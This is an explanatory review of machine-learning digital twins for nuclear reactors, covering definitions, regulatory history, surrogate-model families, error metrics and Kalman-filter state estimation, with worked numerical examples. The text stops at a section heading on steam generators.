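# AI-based digital twins of nuclear reactor systems: what has been built, and the gaps in validation and safety assurance

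## What is a digital twin of a nuclear plant?

A digital twin of a nuclear plant is a set of computer models of a real reactor, or one of its components, that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the equipment. The models use these measurements to estimate conditions inside the equipment, including places no instrument reaches, and often to forecast future conditions. Operators, maintenance planners or a control system can then act on the results. Aerospace and manufacturing firms used digital twins before nuclear engineers adopted them. Engineers turned to machine learning mainly because the established physics codes, which solve equations for neutrons, heat, flow or chemistry, often run too slowly to keep up with an operating plant.

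### The plant and its chain reaction

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, nuclear fuel heats water that stays liquid because it is under high pressure. The core sits inside a steel vessel and contains 150 to 200 fuel assemblies, according to *Pressurized Water Reactors*, a primer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Pumps drive water up through the core and around a closed circuit called the primary loop. Each pump moves about 100,000 gallons (380,000 litres) a minute, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady with electric heaters and a cold spray. The hot water from the core runs through the many narrow tubes of a steam generator. Water in a separate secondary circuit boils around the outside of these tubes, and the steam drives the turbine.

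Operators regulate the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and with boron dissolved in the coolant. Pushing the rods in shuts the reactor down quickly. Instruments record temperatures, pressures, flows and neutron levels, but only at a limited number of points, and some conditions go unmeasured for months. One is clogging, the slow build-up of iron oxide in the plates that hold the steam generator's tubes in place. *Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that the French utility EDF is developing for this problem. EDF's inspectors can see the deposits only by sending in a camera during a shutdown, and usually only at the topmost plate.

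Each fission in the core releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. The effective multiplication factor, k_eff, is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one. Power is steady when k_eff is 1, rises when it is above 1, and falls when it is below 1. Almost all the neutrons appear at once, but a small share, called the delayed neutron fraction or beta, emerges seconds later from decaying fission products. Beta is 0.0065 for uranium-235 and 0.0021 for plutonium-239, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook.

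Without that small share nobody could control a reactor. A worked example in the DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* takes a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The weighted average is

(1 − 0.0065) × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.0813 s,

which is some 1,600 times longer than the prompt figure. Dividing the generation time by (k_eff − 1) gives a rough value for the time in which power grows by a factor of 2.7. For a k_eff of 1.001 that time would be a twentieth of a second on prompt neutrons alone. With the delayed ones it is about 80 seconds, slow enough for rods and people.

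This brake fails once k_eff exceeds 1 by beta or more, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves. In an example from training material by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, an excess of 0.012 multiplies power more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second, counting prompt neutrons only. The error that a core model can tolerate must therefore be judged against beta. An error of 0.001 in a calculated k_eff is only about a tenth of a per cent, but in uranium fuel it equals about 15 per cent of beta, the margin between a steady reactor and one that no operator could control.

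### Model, shadow and twin

The term "digital twin" has no settled meaning. *Project Summary of Digital Twin Regulatory Viability in Nuclear Energy Applications* (Yadav, Eskins and colleagues, 2022) notes that a literature review for the NRC found 46 definitions. The most useful distinction comes from factory engineering. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorts published work by how closely each system is tied to its physical counterpart. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the plant automatically but sends nothing back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on full twins and more on the other two.

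*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to reactors and notes that one-way data flow is typical of nuclear sites that isolate their systems against cyber attack. A shadow may therefore be a deliberate choice, because a link that carries nothing into the plant gives an intruder no route to the controls.

Definitions differ most over what the model must send back to the physical system. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) requires that a twin be able to control its physical counterpart, and says that digital shadows are often "generously labeled" as twins. It also describes an intermediate case, the human-supervised twin, which has the technical means to control the equipment but not the permission. The definition in *Digital Twin Concepts with Uncertainty for Nuclear Power Applications* (2021) is also demanding,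 as it includes real-time, automated, two-way exchange.

The NRC's definition is looser. Its *Digital Twins* describes a twin as a virtual counterpart of a real object or process, "synchronized at a frequency and fidelity sufficient to maintain state concurrence". State concurrence means that the model matches the plant's present condition closely enough for its intended use. How often the model must be updated depends on how fast the equipment changes. *Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies* (Yadav, Wells and colleagues, 2022) gives intervals of fractions of a second for a reactor core and weeks or months for a concrete structure. The NRC also expects the twin to send something back to the plant, which can be a diagnosis, a maintenance recommendation or a control signal. Finally, it expects the twin to yield insight that was not feasible before,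 so a screen that only repeats sensor readings would not qualify.

*Digital Twin* (2020), by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), gives a similar definition, in which a twin imitates a particular physical asset or group of assets, is updated with data from it throughout its life cycle, and serves as a basis for decisions. The definition does not explicitly require two-way exchange, but it does presuppose a physical asset, so a simulation of a reactor that has not been built is a digital model rather than a twin.

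Jaber and colleagues attribute to the AIAA a stricter definition, in which "bidirectional interaction" is central. The wording actually comes from a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which MIT Proto Ventures' *Digital twins* quotes and cites.

Whether EDF's steam generator project counts as a digital twin depends on the definition. Jaber and colleagues argue that clogging develops so slowly that the twin need not run online; engineers can correct the forecast when new inspection data arrive. This makes it a digital model under Kritzinger and Karner's definition. It could still qualify as a twin under the NRC's, since an update every few months may be enough to keep pace with a process that takes years. Jaber and colleagues' argument is reasonable for clogging but would not hold for a reactor core.

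Other projects called digital twins fit the term less well. Theos and colleagues find that most nuclear work remains conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test rigs, and that academic groups mostly use simulated or unsynchronised data because live plant data are hard to get. They present their own twin at Purdue University, so they have some interest in describing the field as thin, but they also credit a near-real-time twin of a small reactor at Idaho State University. Industry also commonly uses the term loosely. A French project begun in 2020 set out to build a "twin" of every power reactor in the country. Yadav, Wells and colleagues say its purpose is operator training and engineering studies, neither of which needs a live connection to a reactor.

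A workable definition of a digital twin, close to the NRC's, is a model that is kept current with data from a physical system and whose output informs or makes decisions about that system. This excludes assistants built on large language models that search a plant's procedures and maintenance records and answer questions about them, because they contain no model of the plant's physical state and are not updated by a stream of measurements. Surveys sometimes don't make this distinction. Theos and colleagues, for example, include among industry's digital twin efforts a language model that the utility Exelon trained on old incident reports to identify failure modes. An operator could well use a language model to query a twin, but the twin would be the underlying plant model.

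### What machine learning is for

One reason to use machine learning in a digital twin is speed. A single run of EDF's clogging code takes about five hours on its high-performance computers. Estimating the uncertainty of a forecast can take a thousand runs with varied inputs, which would take about seven months if run one after another. Jaber and colleagues therefore train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that learns from a limited set of runs to reproduce the code's output. Speed matters even more for a twin of the reactor core, because the twin cannot maintain state concurrence if its calculations finish after the core's state has changed.

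The other reason is the shortage of sensors. A few detectors around a core do not measure the neutron distribution inside it, and a camera at the top plate of a steam generator does not show the plates below. State estimation combines a model with the available measurements to infer the unmeasured quantities. Machine learning can supply a fast model for this, or learn the relationship between measured and unmeasured quantities directly from examples. In reactor work those examples usually come from a physics code, because nobody has measured the quantities to be inferred, so any error in the code passes into the estimate.

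### Uses, and what an error costs

Engineers can use such models to design a plant, plan its maintenance, advise its operators, control it, or analyse its safety for a licence. The same numerical error has very different consequences in each of these uses.

Engineers have years to find a design error. Yadav, Wells and colleagues report that the reactor developers Kairos Power and X-energy envisage using twins to move quickly through successive prototypes of plant subsystems. Each prototype also tests the model. An error costs more to fix the later it is found, but tests and reviews can still catch it before the reactor operates.

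Operators also have time to correct maintenance forecasts, because a later inspection can expose an error. If EDF's twin overstates clogging, the company stops a reactor for an unnecessary chemical cleaning. If the twin understates it, deposits left in place redirect the flow and raise the risk of vibration and ruptured tubes, though Jaber and colleagues do not regard clogging as a major safety threat.

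When a digital twin advises operators, they may have only minutes to check its output. An operator can compare a recommendation with the instruments and reject it, but this is a safeguard only if the mistake is visible. Yadav, Wells and colleagues suggest that during a plant event a twin could sort information so that operators see the most important items first. An operator may notice an absurd reading at the top of such a list, but an important alarm that the software has ranked too low is much harder to notice.

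Automatic control acts without waiting for a person. Conventional plant controllers compare a measurement with a fixed set-point and correct the difference. Yadav, Wells and colleagues describe twin-based controllers that would adjust their own behaviour, search for the best action and need less supervision. A wrong estimate could then move a rod or a valve before anyone had checked the estimate, leaving separate protection equipment to limit the consequences.

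Errors in licensing analysis may be the hardest to find, even though the analysis doesn't control any equipment. Analysts calculate how the plant would behave in accidents that nobody will stage at full scale, and the results help to set the limits within which the plant runs for decades. If the calculation is too favourable, ordinary operation won't reveal the error because it never reaches accident conditions. Yadav, Wells and colleagues raise the possibility of operating limits that vary with the plant's actual state. A twin that supplied that state would help to set the limits as well as observe them, and the NRC would have to evaluate and approve the approach first.

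The law separates what is "safety-related" at a nuclear plant from what is not. In the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary*, the term applies to systems, structures, procedures and controls that must keep working during and after the accidents and other events a plant's design has to withstand, including those needed to shut the reactor down. Yadav, Wells and colleagues found in 2022 that current and near-term twin projects were mostly aimed at non-safety systems.

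### Checking a model

Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly or meets its specification. Validation means checking the model against measurements of the real system, for the use its builders intend. Good agreement at steady full power, for example, is not evidence that the model is accurate for a sudden loss of coolant flow. For EDF's clogging code, verification checks whether the software computes the growth of deposits as the equations prescribe, and validation checks whether the computed deposits match those seen on camera.

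A surrogate adds another comparison, between its output and that of the code it approximates, which can easily be mistaken for validation. Jaber and colleagues report a score close to 1, the best possible, for how well one of their surrogates predicts the output of the clogging code. This score doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts clogging in real steam generators, because a surrogate that reproduces its code perfectly also reproduces the code's errors.

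Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far a prediction may be from the truth, and why. Some uncertainty comes from chance and cannot be reduced, but better data can reduce the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, such as a poorly known chemical property. This second kind can be large. When Jaber and colleagues ran the clogging code across the plausible range of its uncertain inputs, the simulated histories varied so widely that the first estimate of remaining useful life (the time until clogging reaches a set limit) was almost useless for planning maintenance.

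### How the subject reached the regulator

The NRC began its digital twin project in 2020, before any plant operator had an urgent request for it to consider. Idaho National Laboratory led the work, with Oak Ridge National Laboratory as partner. More than 400 people attended the first public workshop that December. The project produced a survey of the technology in June 2021 and a study of technical gaps in December 2021. In August 2022 it added a report on the regulated activities that twins might affect and a summary of the project. The summary, by Yadav, Eskins and colleagues, lists verifying and validating integrated models among the key challenges, along with adequate sensors and trustworthy machine learning.

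The NRC published a report on sensors and communication in February 2023 and one on safeguards and security that September. The series did not create a route to approval. The 2022 reports carry a notice that they set no requirements and do not bind the Commission. The NRC's work on twins has moved towards narrower applications, with two reports in 2025 on monitoring the condition of equipment. *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring* (Torres Davis, 2025), a talk that did not represent an agreed NRC position, described staff evaluating twins for in-service testing, the periodic checks that pumps and valves still work.

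## How do the models inside a twin work?

The software in a reactor twin usually combines a surrogate model with a state estimator. Engineers build the surrogate in advance from runs of the simulation code. The estimator corrects the surrogate's calculation whenever a live or newly collected measurement arrives.

### Making a surrogate

EDF's clogging code takes five hours per run, and fitting its uncertain inputs to inspection data could take 10,000 runs. One after another, these would take 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years. Adding processors would help only to a limited extent, because the usual sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, picks each new set of inputs by randomly altering the last one, so each run can't start until the previous one finishes. The runs that train a surrogate are independent, so they can be done in parallel. If 500 were enough, a cluster that could handle 100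 at a time would finish in 25 hours, and the surrogate could then do the 10,000 evaluations in minutes.

Building a surrogate begins with choosing its inputs and a range for each. Daniell, Naskar and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Informed Multi-Stage Deep Learning Framework Development*, built a neural network that predicts the power at which a small research reactor in Missouri will settle after a change. The network isn't strictly a surrogate, since its data came from plant records, but the preparation is the same. The researchers used the control rod heights before and after each change as inputs, because the rods have the most influence on the chain reaction. They divided each height by the rod's full travel of 24 inches, and replaced the power P in watts with ln P / ln 200,000, to put powers from a few watts to the reactor's full 200 kilowatts on a manageable scale. They left out shutdowns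 and any change that took more than an hour, so the network has no basis for predicting either.

A code may have dozens of inputs, most of which hardly affect its output, and sensitivity analysis finds the ones that do. *Sobol' indices*, for example, give the share of the output's variance that comes from each input. EDF's researchers applied them to the clogging code in *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024), using a neural network as the surrogate.

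Next, engineers run the code at points spread across the chosen ranges. A regular grid soon needs too many runs, as ten values for each of seven inputs would mean ten million. Random sampling avoids this, and space-filling designs cover the ranges more evenly. A Latin hypercube, for instance, divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice.

Each run also has to be accurate enough without using more computing time than necessary. For Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, Theos and colleagues needed about 2,500 runs of a code that follows simulated neutrons one by one. At two hours each, the runs would have taken 5,000 hours. Accuracy hardly improved beyond a certain number of simulated neutrons, so they limited each run to that number. This cut each run to about 18 minutes and the total to 750 hours.

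Engineers then fit the surrogate by adjusting its coefficients until its output matches the code's on the training runs. A flexible surrogate can match every training run and still be badly wrong between them, so engineers hold some runs back for testing. When runs are scarce, they often use cross-validation. Theos and colleagues, for example, split their runs into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

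How hard the test is depends on which runs are held back from training. In *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates for the flow around steam generator tubes on 45 simulations with inlet speeds between 0.1 and 0.6 metres per second, and used five more to check the training. They then tested the surrogates at 0.4 metres per second, which was within the training range and close to training speeds on both sides, and at 0.7, which was a harder test because it was outside the range. But 0.7 is only a little outside the range, so this test doesn't show how the surrogates would perform with a stopped pump or a reversed flow.

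Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. Daniell and colleagues had only 542 usable transients from operators' logs, so they generated more by randomly shifting the rod heights in the real ones and calculating the resulting power with a textbook formula. They trained the network on the generated transients and kept the real ones for testing, so the network had trained on variations of its own test cases.

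Price, Riva and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *CTF4Nuclear* that developers usually have the test data as well as the training data, and can retrain a model until it does well on the test. To prevent this, they propose a shared benchmark in which an independent referee keeps the test set hidden.

After deployment, the models receive live inputs instead of sampled ones. Someone has to check that these inputs stay within the training ranges, because most surrogates will return a number for any input. Theos and colleagues conclude from their experience that validation before deployment is not enough. Plant conditions drift away from the training data, and real signals contain noise and gaps that simulations lack, so engineers must reassess the models against new data and sometimes retrain them.

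### Measuring the error

Three scores appear often in this literature. In each, yᵢ is the reference value in test case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the reference values over M cases.

RMSE = √[ (1/M) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

relative L2 error = √[ Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ] / √[ Σ yᵢ² ]

The root mean square error (RMSE) gives a typical size of error, in the same units as the predicted quantity. R-squared compares the surrogate's predictions with always predicting the mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones. EDF's papers call this measure Q² when it is calculated on held-out runs. The relative L2 error suits whole fields, such as a temperature map, and expresses the total error as a fraction of the field's overall magnitude.

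R² can make a surrogate look better than it is, because it depends on how widely the test values vary. Suppose a surrogate predicts k_eff with an RMSE of 0.001. If the test values have a standard deviation of 0.05, because they include deep shutdown, then R² is 1 − (0.001/0.05)² = 0.9996. If the test values all lie near criticality, with a standard deviation of 0.002, the same RMSE gives an R² of 0.75.

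An error score is also hard to interpret when its units are unclear. Theos and colleagues report an R² of 0.9988 and an RMSE of 0.0097 for a PUR-1 surrogate that predicts k_eff from rod heights. The RMSE probably refers to rescaled values, because the two scores together imply that the test values had a standard deviation of about 0.28, far more than control rods could plausibly cause in k_eff. If the RMSE were an error in k_eff, it would exceed the reactor's beta, which they calculate as 0.0075. An operator who wanted to know how close the reactor was to the prompt-critical limit would need the error in k_eff itself.

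A low relative L2 error can hide a missing phenomenon. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, water flowing past the tubes sheds a regular train of vortices. At 0.4 metres per second, one surrogate had an error of 0.0745 on the velocity field but reproduced only the average flow and none of the vortices. Another reproduced the vortices but had a higher error, 0.0872. Its vortices were slightly out of step with the reference, and a misplaced vortex adds to the error twice, once where it should be and once where it is. The first surrogate may be good enough for estimating average pressure loss, but it would be useless for predicting tube vibration, which the vortices help to cause.

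### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from the assumption that nearby inputs give similar outputs. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp[ −(x − x′)² / 2ℓ² ],

where ℓ is a length scale. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free training data, the prediction at a new input x has

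mean = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k.

Here y is the vector of training outputs, K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and k is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input.

Take two training points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), with ℓ = 1 and a prior variance of 1. The kernel value between them is e^(−0.5) = 0.607, and working through K⁻¹y gives

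mean(x) = 1.582 × k(x, 1) − 0.960 × k(x, 0).

At x = 0.5, halfway between the training points, both kernel values are 0.882. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.17. At x = 3, the kernel values drop to 0.135 and 0.011, so the training points have little effect on the prediction. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.99.

Far from the data, then, the prediction returns to the prior, which here means a value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The growing standard deviation is a useful warning that the input lies outside the training range, and most neural networks give no such warning unless their designers add one. Its size, however, rests on an assumption. It can never exceed 1 in this example because someone chose 1 as the prior's standard deviation. If the true relationship is y = x, the right answer at x = 3 is 3, which is 2.8 standard deviations from the prediction.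 The variance formula also doesn't include the training outputs, so once the kernel is fixed, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the training runs lie, not on their results.

Gaussian processes work well with few runs and few inputs. Theos and colleagues tried three kernels for k_eff and made the squared-exponential kernel the default because it had the lowest RMSE. The method scales badly because the work of inverting K grows with the cube of the number of training points. The standard kernel also assumes that the output is equally smooth everywhere, which is wrong for a quantity that changes slowly until the water starts to boil and quickly afterwards.

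### Polynomial chaos expansions

A polynomial chaos expansion, which involves no chaos in the usual sense, writes the code's output as a weighted sum of polynomials in its uncertain inputs X:

ĝ(X) = Σ c_α Ψ_α(X).

Each Ψ_α is a polynomial, and each c_α is a coefficient fitted to the training runs. Analysts choose polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other and have unit variance under the assumed distribution of the inputs. The mean output is then the constant coefficient c₀, and the variance is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients. Grouping these squares by input gives the Sobol' indices, which rank the inputs by how much they contribute to the variance. One set of training runs is therefore enough to build the surrogate, estimate the spread of its output and rank the inputs. This makes the method attractive for problems like clogging, where the uncertainty of the forecast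 matters as much as the forecast. EDF uses a version that predicts the whole history of clogging instead of a single number.

Polynomial models can need many terms. A model with d inputs and polynomials up to degree p has (d + p)! / (d! p!) coefficients, or 286 for ten inputs and degree three, and 1,771 for twenty inputs at the same degree. Sparse methods keep only the terms that matter, but they still rely on a smooth response. If the response changes abruptly at a threshold, the polynomials oscillate around it.

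Polynomials tend to grow without bound outside the training range. The first-degree polynomial through the two points in the earlier example is the line y = x, which gives 3 at x = 3, where the Gaussian process gave 0.20. Both surrogates fit the data exactly, so we can't use the data to choose between them. They differ at x = 3 because a surrogate's predictions beyond its data come from its mathematical form.

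### Reduced-order models

Many codes produce fields with thousands or millions of values. The flux map for PUR-1, for example, divides the core region into 100 × 100 × 100 cells. Neighbouring values in a field vary together, so a handful of patterns can often reproduce most of it. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) finds them. Analysts collect snapshots of the field from many runs or moments, subtract the average, and compute the set of patterns φₖ that captures the most variation with the fewest members. The field becomes

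u(x, t) ≈ ū(x) + a₁(t) φ₁(x) + … + a_r(t) φ_r(x),

and the model has to predict only the r amplitudes aₖ. Each pattern has a singular value, whose square measures how much of the variation it accounts for. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the squares are 100, 9 and 1, so two patterns capture 109/110, or 99 per cent.

The amplitudes can come from two kinds of model. An *intrusive* model inserts the patterns into the governing equations and solves the much smaller system that results. This keeps the physics, but engineers need access to the code's internal workings. A *non-intrusive* model treats the code as a black box and fits a surrogate to the amplitudes. EDF's researchers compress clogging histories in a related way (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, *Fusion of heterogeneous data for robust degradation prognostics*, 2025).

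No combination of patterns can produce a shape that was absent from the snapshots. Moving fronts are also hard to represent, because a sharp edge travelling through the core requires many fixed patterns. The 99 per cent criterion can mislead in safety work, since a small hot spot accounts for very little of the total variation and may fall within the 1 per cent that the analyst discards. Autoencoders, neural networks that compress a field into a few numbers and then rebuild it, can represent curved relationships, while POD can only add patterns together, but they also tend to lose fine detail.

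### Neural operators

A neural operator maps one function to another, such as an initial flow field to the flow at every later moment, whereas an ordinary surrogate maps one list of numbers to another. Neural operators can predict the whole period at once, while many forecasting networks predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the next input, so errors build up.

The deep operator network, or DeepONet, consists of two networks. The branch network reads the input function u at a fixed set of points and returns numbers b₁ to b_p. The trunk network reads the place or time y at which someone wants the answer and returns t₁ to t_p. The prediction is

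G(u)(y) ≈ b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b_p t_p.

This resembles POD in that the trunk supplies the patterns and the branch supplies their amplitudes, but here training determines both. Because y is an input, a user can ask for the solution at any point.

The Fourier neural operator instead passes the whole field through a series of layers. Each layer computes

V_new = σ( W V + F⁻¹[ R · F(V) ] ),

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits a field into waves of different lengths, R and W are trained weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The term with W acts at each point separately, while the Fourier term lets every part of the field influence every other part. To save computing, the layer keeps only the longer waves. The standard version also needs data on a regular grid, so Lee and colleagues had to interpolate their irregular mesh first.

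Both kinds need many complete simulations, and both suffer from spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit slow, smooth variation long before rapid variation. This is why some of Lee and colleagues' surrogates failed to reproduce the vortices. Doubling the number of waves in the Fourier operator from 12 to 24 made little difference. They fixed the problem in DeepONet by giving its trunk several copies of the time coordinate, multiplied by factors of up to 500. Stretching time makes a rapid oscillation slower, so the network can fit it. A similar rescaling of the Fourier operator's input did not restore the vortices.

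### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network adds the governing equations to its training target. The equations of point kinetics, which treat the core as a single point, make a compact example:

dn/dt = [(ρ − β)/Λ] n + Σ λᵢCᵢ.

Here n is the number of neutrons and ρ the reactivity, (k_eff − 1)/k_eff. Λ is the average time between prompt generations, and Cᵢ counts the fission products, called precursors, that release delayed neutrons at the rate λᵢ. A network proposes curves for n and Cᵢ over time. Software differentiates the curves exactly and computes the residual r, the amount by which the left side of the equation differs from the right. Training then minimises

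loss = average of (predicted n − known n)² + w × average of r²,

with similar terms for the precursor equations and the starting conditions. The weight w sets how much the equations count relative to the data.

The method can work with very few data because the equations can be checked at any moment without running a simulation code. But the physics enters only as a penalty, so the network may violate conservation of energy slightly where that improves the fit elsewhere. *An Adjoint-Based Differentiable Physics Framework for Online Parameter Inversion* (Li, Huang and Deng, 2026) lists the loss of hard physical constraints among the method's drawbacks. The basic version also solves one case at a time and must be retrained for each new rod movement. Mixed time scales make training harder. With a beta of 0.0065 and a Λ of 0.00005 seconds, the prompt term acts at a rate of 130 per second, while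 the slowest precursors in PUR-1 decay at 0.013 per second, a ratio of about 10,000. Errors in the fast term can then swamp the slow term, which determines how the reactor behaves over minutes.

### Shallow recurrent decoders

Shallow recurrent decoders address the shortage of sensors directly. They take the recent history of a few sensors and return the entire field:

h(t) = R[ s(t − L), …, s(t) ],  û(t) = D[ h(t) ].

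The recurrent network R condenses the last L readings s into a short summary h, and the decoder D, a small ordinary network, expands the summary into a field. Three readings taken at one instant can't determine thousands of temperatures. The histories of three sensors contain more information because a disturbance reaches different sensors at different times and with different strengths. Price and colleagues cite work on simulated molten salt reactors in which such decoders rebuilt the full state of the core from as few as three sensors outside it. The rebuilt state can include quantities that the sensors don't measure, such as coolant velocity.

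Training requires sensor histories paired with complete simulated fields, so the decoder reproduces the simulated relationship between boundary readings and the interior. If the real core has a blocked channel that no training run included, the decoder will still return a plausible field based on the cases it was trained on. If two different core states produce the same sensor histories, no method can distinguish them using only those sensors.

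### Choosing between families

No surrogate family is best for every simulation code, so some groups combine several. Jaber and colleagues (2025) take a weighted average of polynomial chaos, Gaussian process and neural network surrogates. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on a poor surrogate, but it can't remove an error that all the surrogates inherit from the same clogging code.

Price and colleagues have made the widest comparison so far, testing 18 methods on data from a simulated molten salt reactor. The twelve tasks included forecasting, noisy data and unfamiliar conditions. A perfect score was 100, and predicting zero everywhere scored 0. A forecast that simply repeated the last observed state averaged 62.7. Only PyKoopman, which fits linear dynamics to transformed variables, scored higher, with 71.0. DeepONet scored 36.6.

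The ranking needs careful reading because the simulated transient changes slowly, which favours repeating the last value, and the training set was deliberately small, which favours simple methods. Each failed task also counted as −100. Reservoir computing, a recurrent network in which only the output layer is trained, averaged 88.7 on the ten tasks it completed but 57.2 overall because it failed two. DeepONet might do better at its more usual task of reproducing a code's results across many operating conditions. The benchmark is still good evidence that any claim for a forecasting model should include a comparison with repeating the last value, since a model can do worse than that and still have a score that sounds respectable.

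### Correcting the model with measurements

A surrogate fed only with rod positions and pump speeds will gradually drift away from the plant. State estimation corrects it. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the plant's state together with a variance, and repeats two steps. The predict step moves the estimate forward with the model and increases the variance, because the model is imperfect. The update step moves the estimate towards the new measurement and reduces the variance. For a single quantity that is measured directly, the update is

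gain K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P,

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement.

Suppose a coolant temperature is estimated at 300 °C with a variance of 3. The model predicts a rise of 1 °C, and model error adds 1 to the variance, so the prediction is 301 °C with a variance of 4. A thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 305 °C. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 301 + 0.8 × (305 − 301) = 304.2 °C, and the variance falls to 0.8. The new estimate is closer to the thermometer reading than to the prediction because the thermometer is more precise.

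The same measurement can also correct the estimate of a quantity that no instrument measures. Suppose the model also predicts the fuel temperature, with a variance of 16 and a covariance of 6 with the coolant temperature, meaning that when one prediction is too low, the other tends to be too low. The gain for the fuel is 6/(4 + 1) = 1.2, so the fuel estimate rises by 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 °C and its variance falls from 16 to 8.8. PUR-1's filter uses the measured neutron signal to correct its precursor estimates in the same way. The covariance comes entirely from the model, and if it is wrong, the coolant reading will correct the fuel estimate by the wrong amount while the stated variance still falls.

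When measurements stop, the filter can run only its predict step. Theos and colleagues use this step to carry the estimate forward with the reactor model when data packets are lost. In the coolant example, the variance grows by 1 at each step, from 0.8 to 10.8 after ten steps, which is a standard deviation of 3.3 °C. This growth assumes that the model's errors are random and partly cancel. If the model instead runs 0.5 °C too cold at every step, the estimate is 5 °C off after ten steps and 20 °C off after forty, when the filter's standard deviation is only 6.4 °C. The filter can therefore work well during a short dropout but badly understate its error during a long one.

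The gap between measurement and prediction can also trigger an alarm. Theos and colleagues divide the square of the gap by its expected variance and compare the result with a threshold. For a single signal, the threshold is 3.84 if 5 per cent false alarms are acceptable, plus an adjustable margin. In the example, the result is 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, so the thermometer reading would not trigger the alarm.

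### Ensembles and slow degradation

The basic Kalman filter assumes a linear model. An ensemble Kalman filter handles nonlinear models by running many copies with slightly different states and estimating the variances and covariances from their spread. It needs no access to the model's equations, so it suits surrogates and black-box codes.

Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, applied a filter of this kind to a reactor cooled by molten salt. No such plant exists, so they used a detailed simulation in its place. The twin's surrogate tracked 42 quantities, but only core power was measured. With 25 copies, the filter corrected the estimated power at each measurement, but it left the surrogate itself unchanged. The surrogate then drifted too high again, so the estimate oscillated. Lim and colleagues then treated a few of the surrogate's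 more than 500 coefficients as part of the state, so that each measurement corrected them too, and the forecasts between measurements improved.

Small ensembles tend to understate uncertainty, a known defect that Lim and colleagues acknowledge. When a filter understates its model's uncertainty, it gives new measurements too little weight. Their year-long demonstration used 20 copies and set the measurement noise to practically zero, so it doesn't show how the filter would perform with a real plant's noisy instruments.

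Clogging calls for an ensemble Kalman *smoother* rather than a filter. A filter advances from one moment to the next, but EDF's code takes one set of constant inputs and returns a history of 40 to 60 years, and inspections are years apart. The smoother treats each complete history as one member of the ensemble, so one inspection corrects every year at once. For example, suppose clogging in three simulated histories reaches 10, 20 and 30 per cent in year 10, and 22, 40 and 58 per cent in year 20. The averages are 20 and 40 per cent, the variance in year 10 is 100, and the covariance between the two years is 180. A camera inspection in year 10 finds 26 per cent, 6 points above the average, with an error variance of 25. The estimate for year 10 rises by 100/125 × 6 = 4.8 points to 24.8 per cent, and the forecast for year 20 rises by 180/125 × 6 = 8.6 points to 48.6 per cent. A real ensemble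 would need far more than three members.

In the EDF procedure described by Jaber and colleagues, engineers first use Bayesian calibration to narrow the ranges of the code's uncertain inputs, then generate histories with the surrogate, and finally apply the smoother to inspections and indirect estimates from routine plant tests. Jaber and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that the error variance of each data source is known beforehand. In the example, an error variance of 100 instead of 25 would have reduced the correction for year 20 from 8.6 points to 5.4.

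Another option is to drop the surrogate and make the physics model itself easier to correct. Variational methods search for the parameter values that best fit a whole window of measurements, so they need to know how the fit changes with each parameter. Li and colleagues wrote a model of a small gas-cooled space reactor in software that can differentiate the entire calculation. One backward pass gives all these sensitivities, however many parameters there are. They compared the method with ensemble filters and unscented filters, which use a few carefully placed copies of the state, in recovering a coefficient that links reflector temperature to reactivity. The data were synthetic and came from a more detailed model.

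No method was best in every case. With every quantity measured, the unscented filter was best at steady state, but during transients the variational method had an average error of 0.43 per cent, about a tenth of the unscented filter's. With only four signals during transients, the variational method and the ensemble filter performed about equally well. Most of the remaining error came from simplifications that made the model differentiable, such as smoothing out sudden valve movements, which shifted the result by about half a per cent. More measurements would not remove that shift. Li and colleagues consider it small enough for tracking slow drift over minutes or hours, but comparable to the accuracy they would need in a safety event that lasts seconds.

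## What has been built for steam generators?

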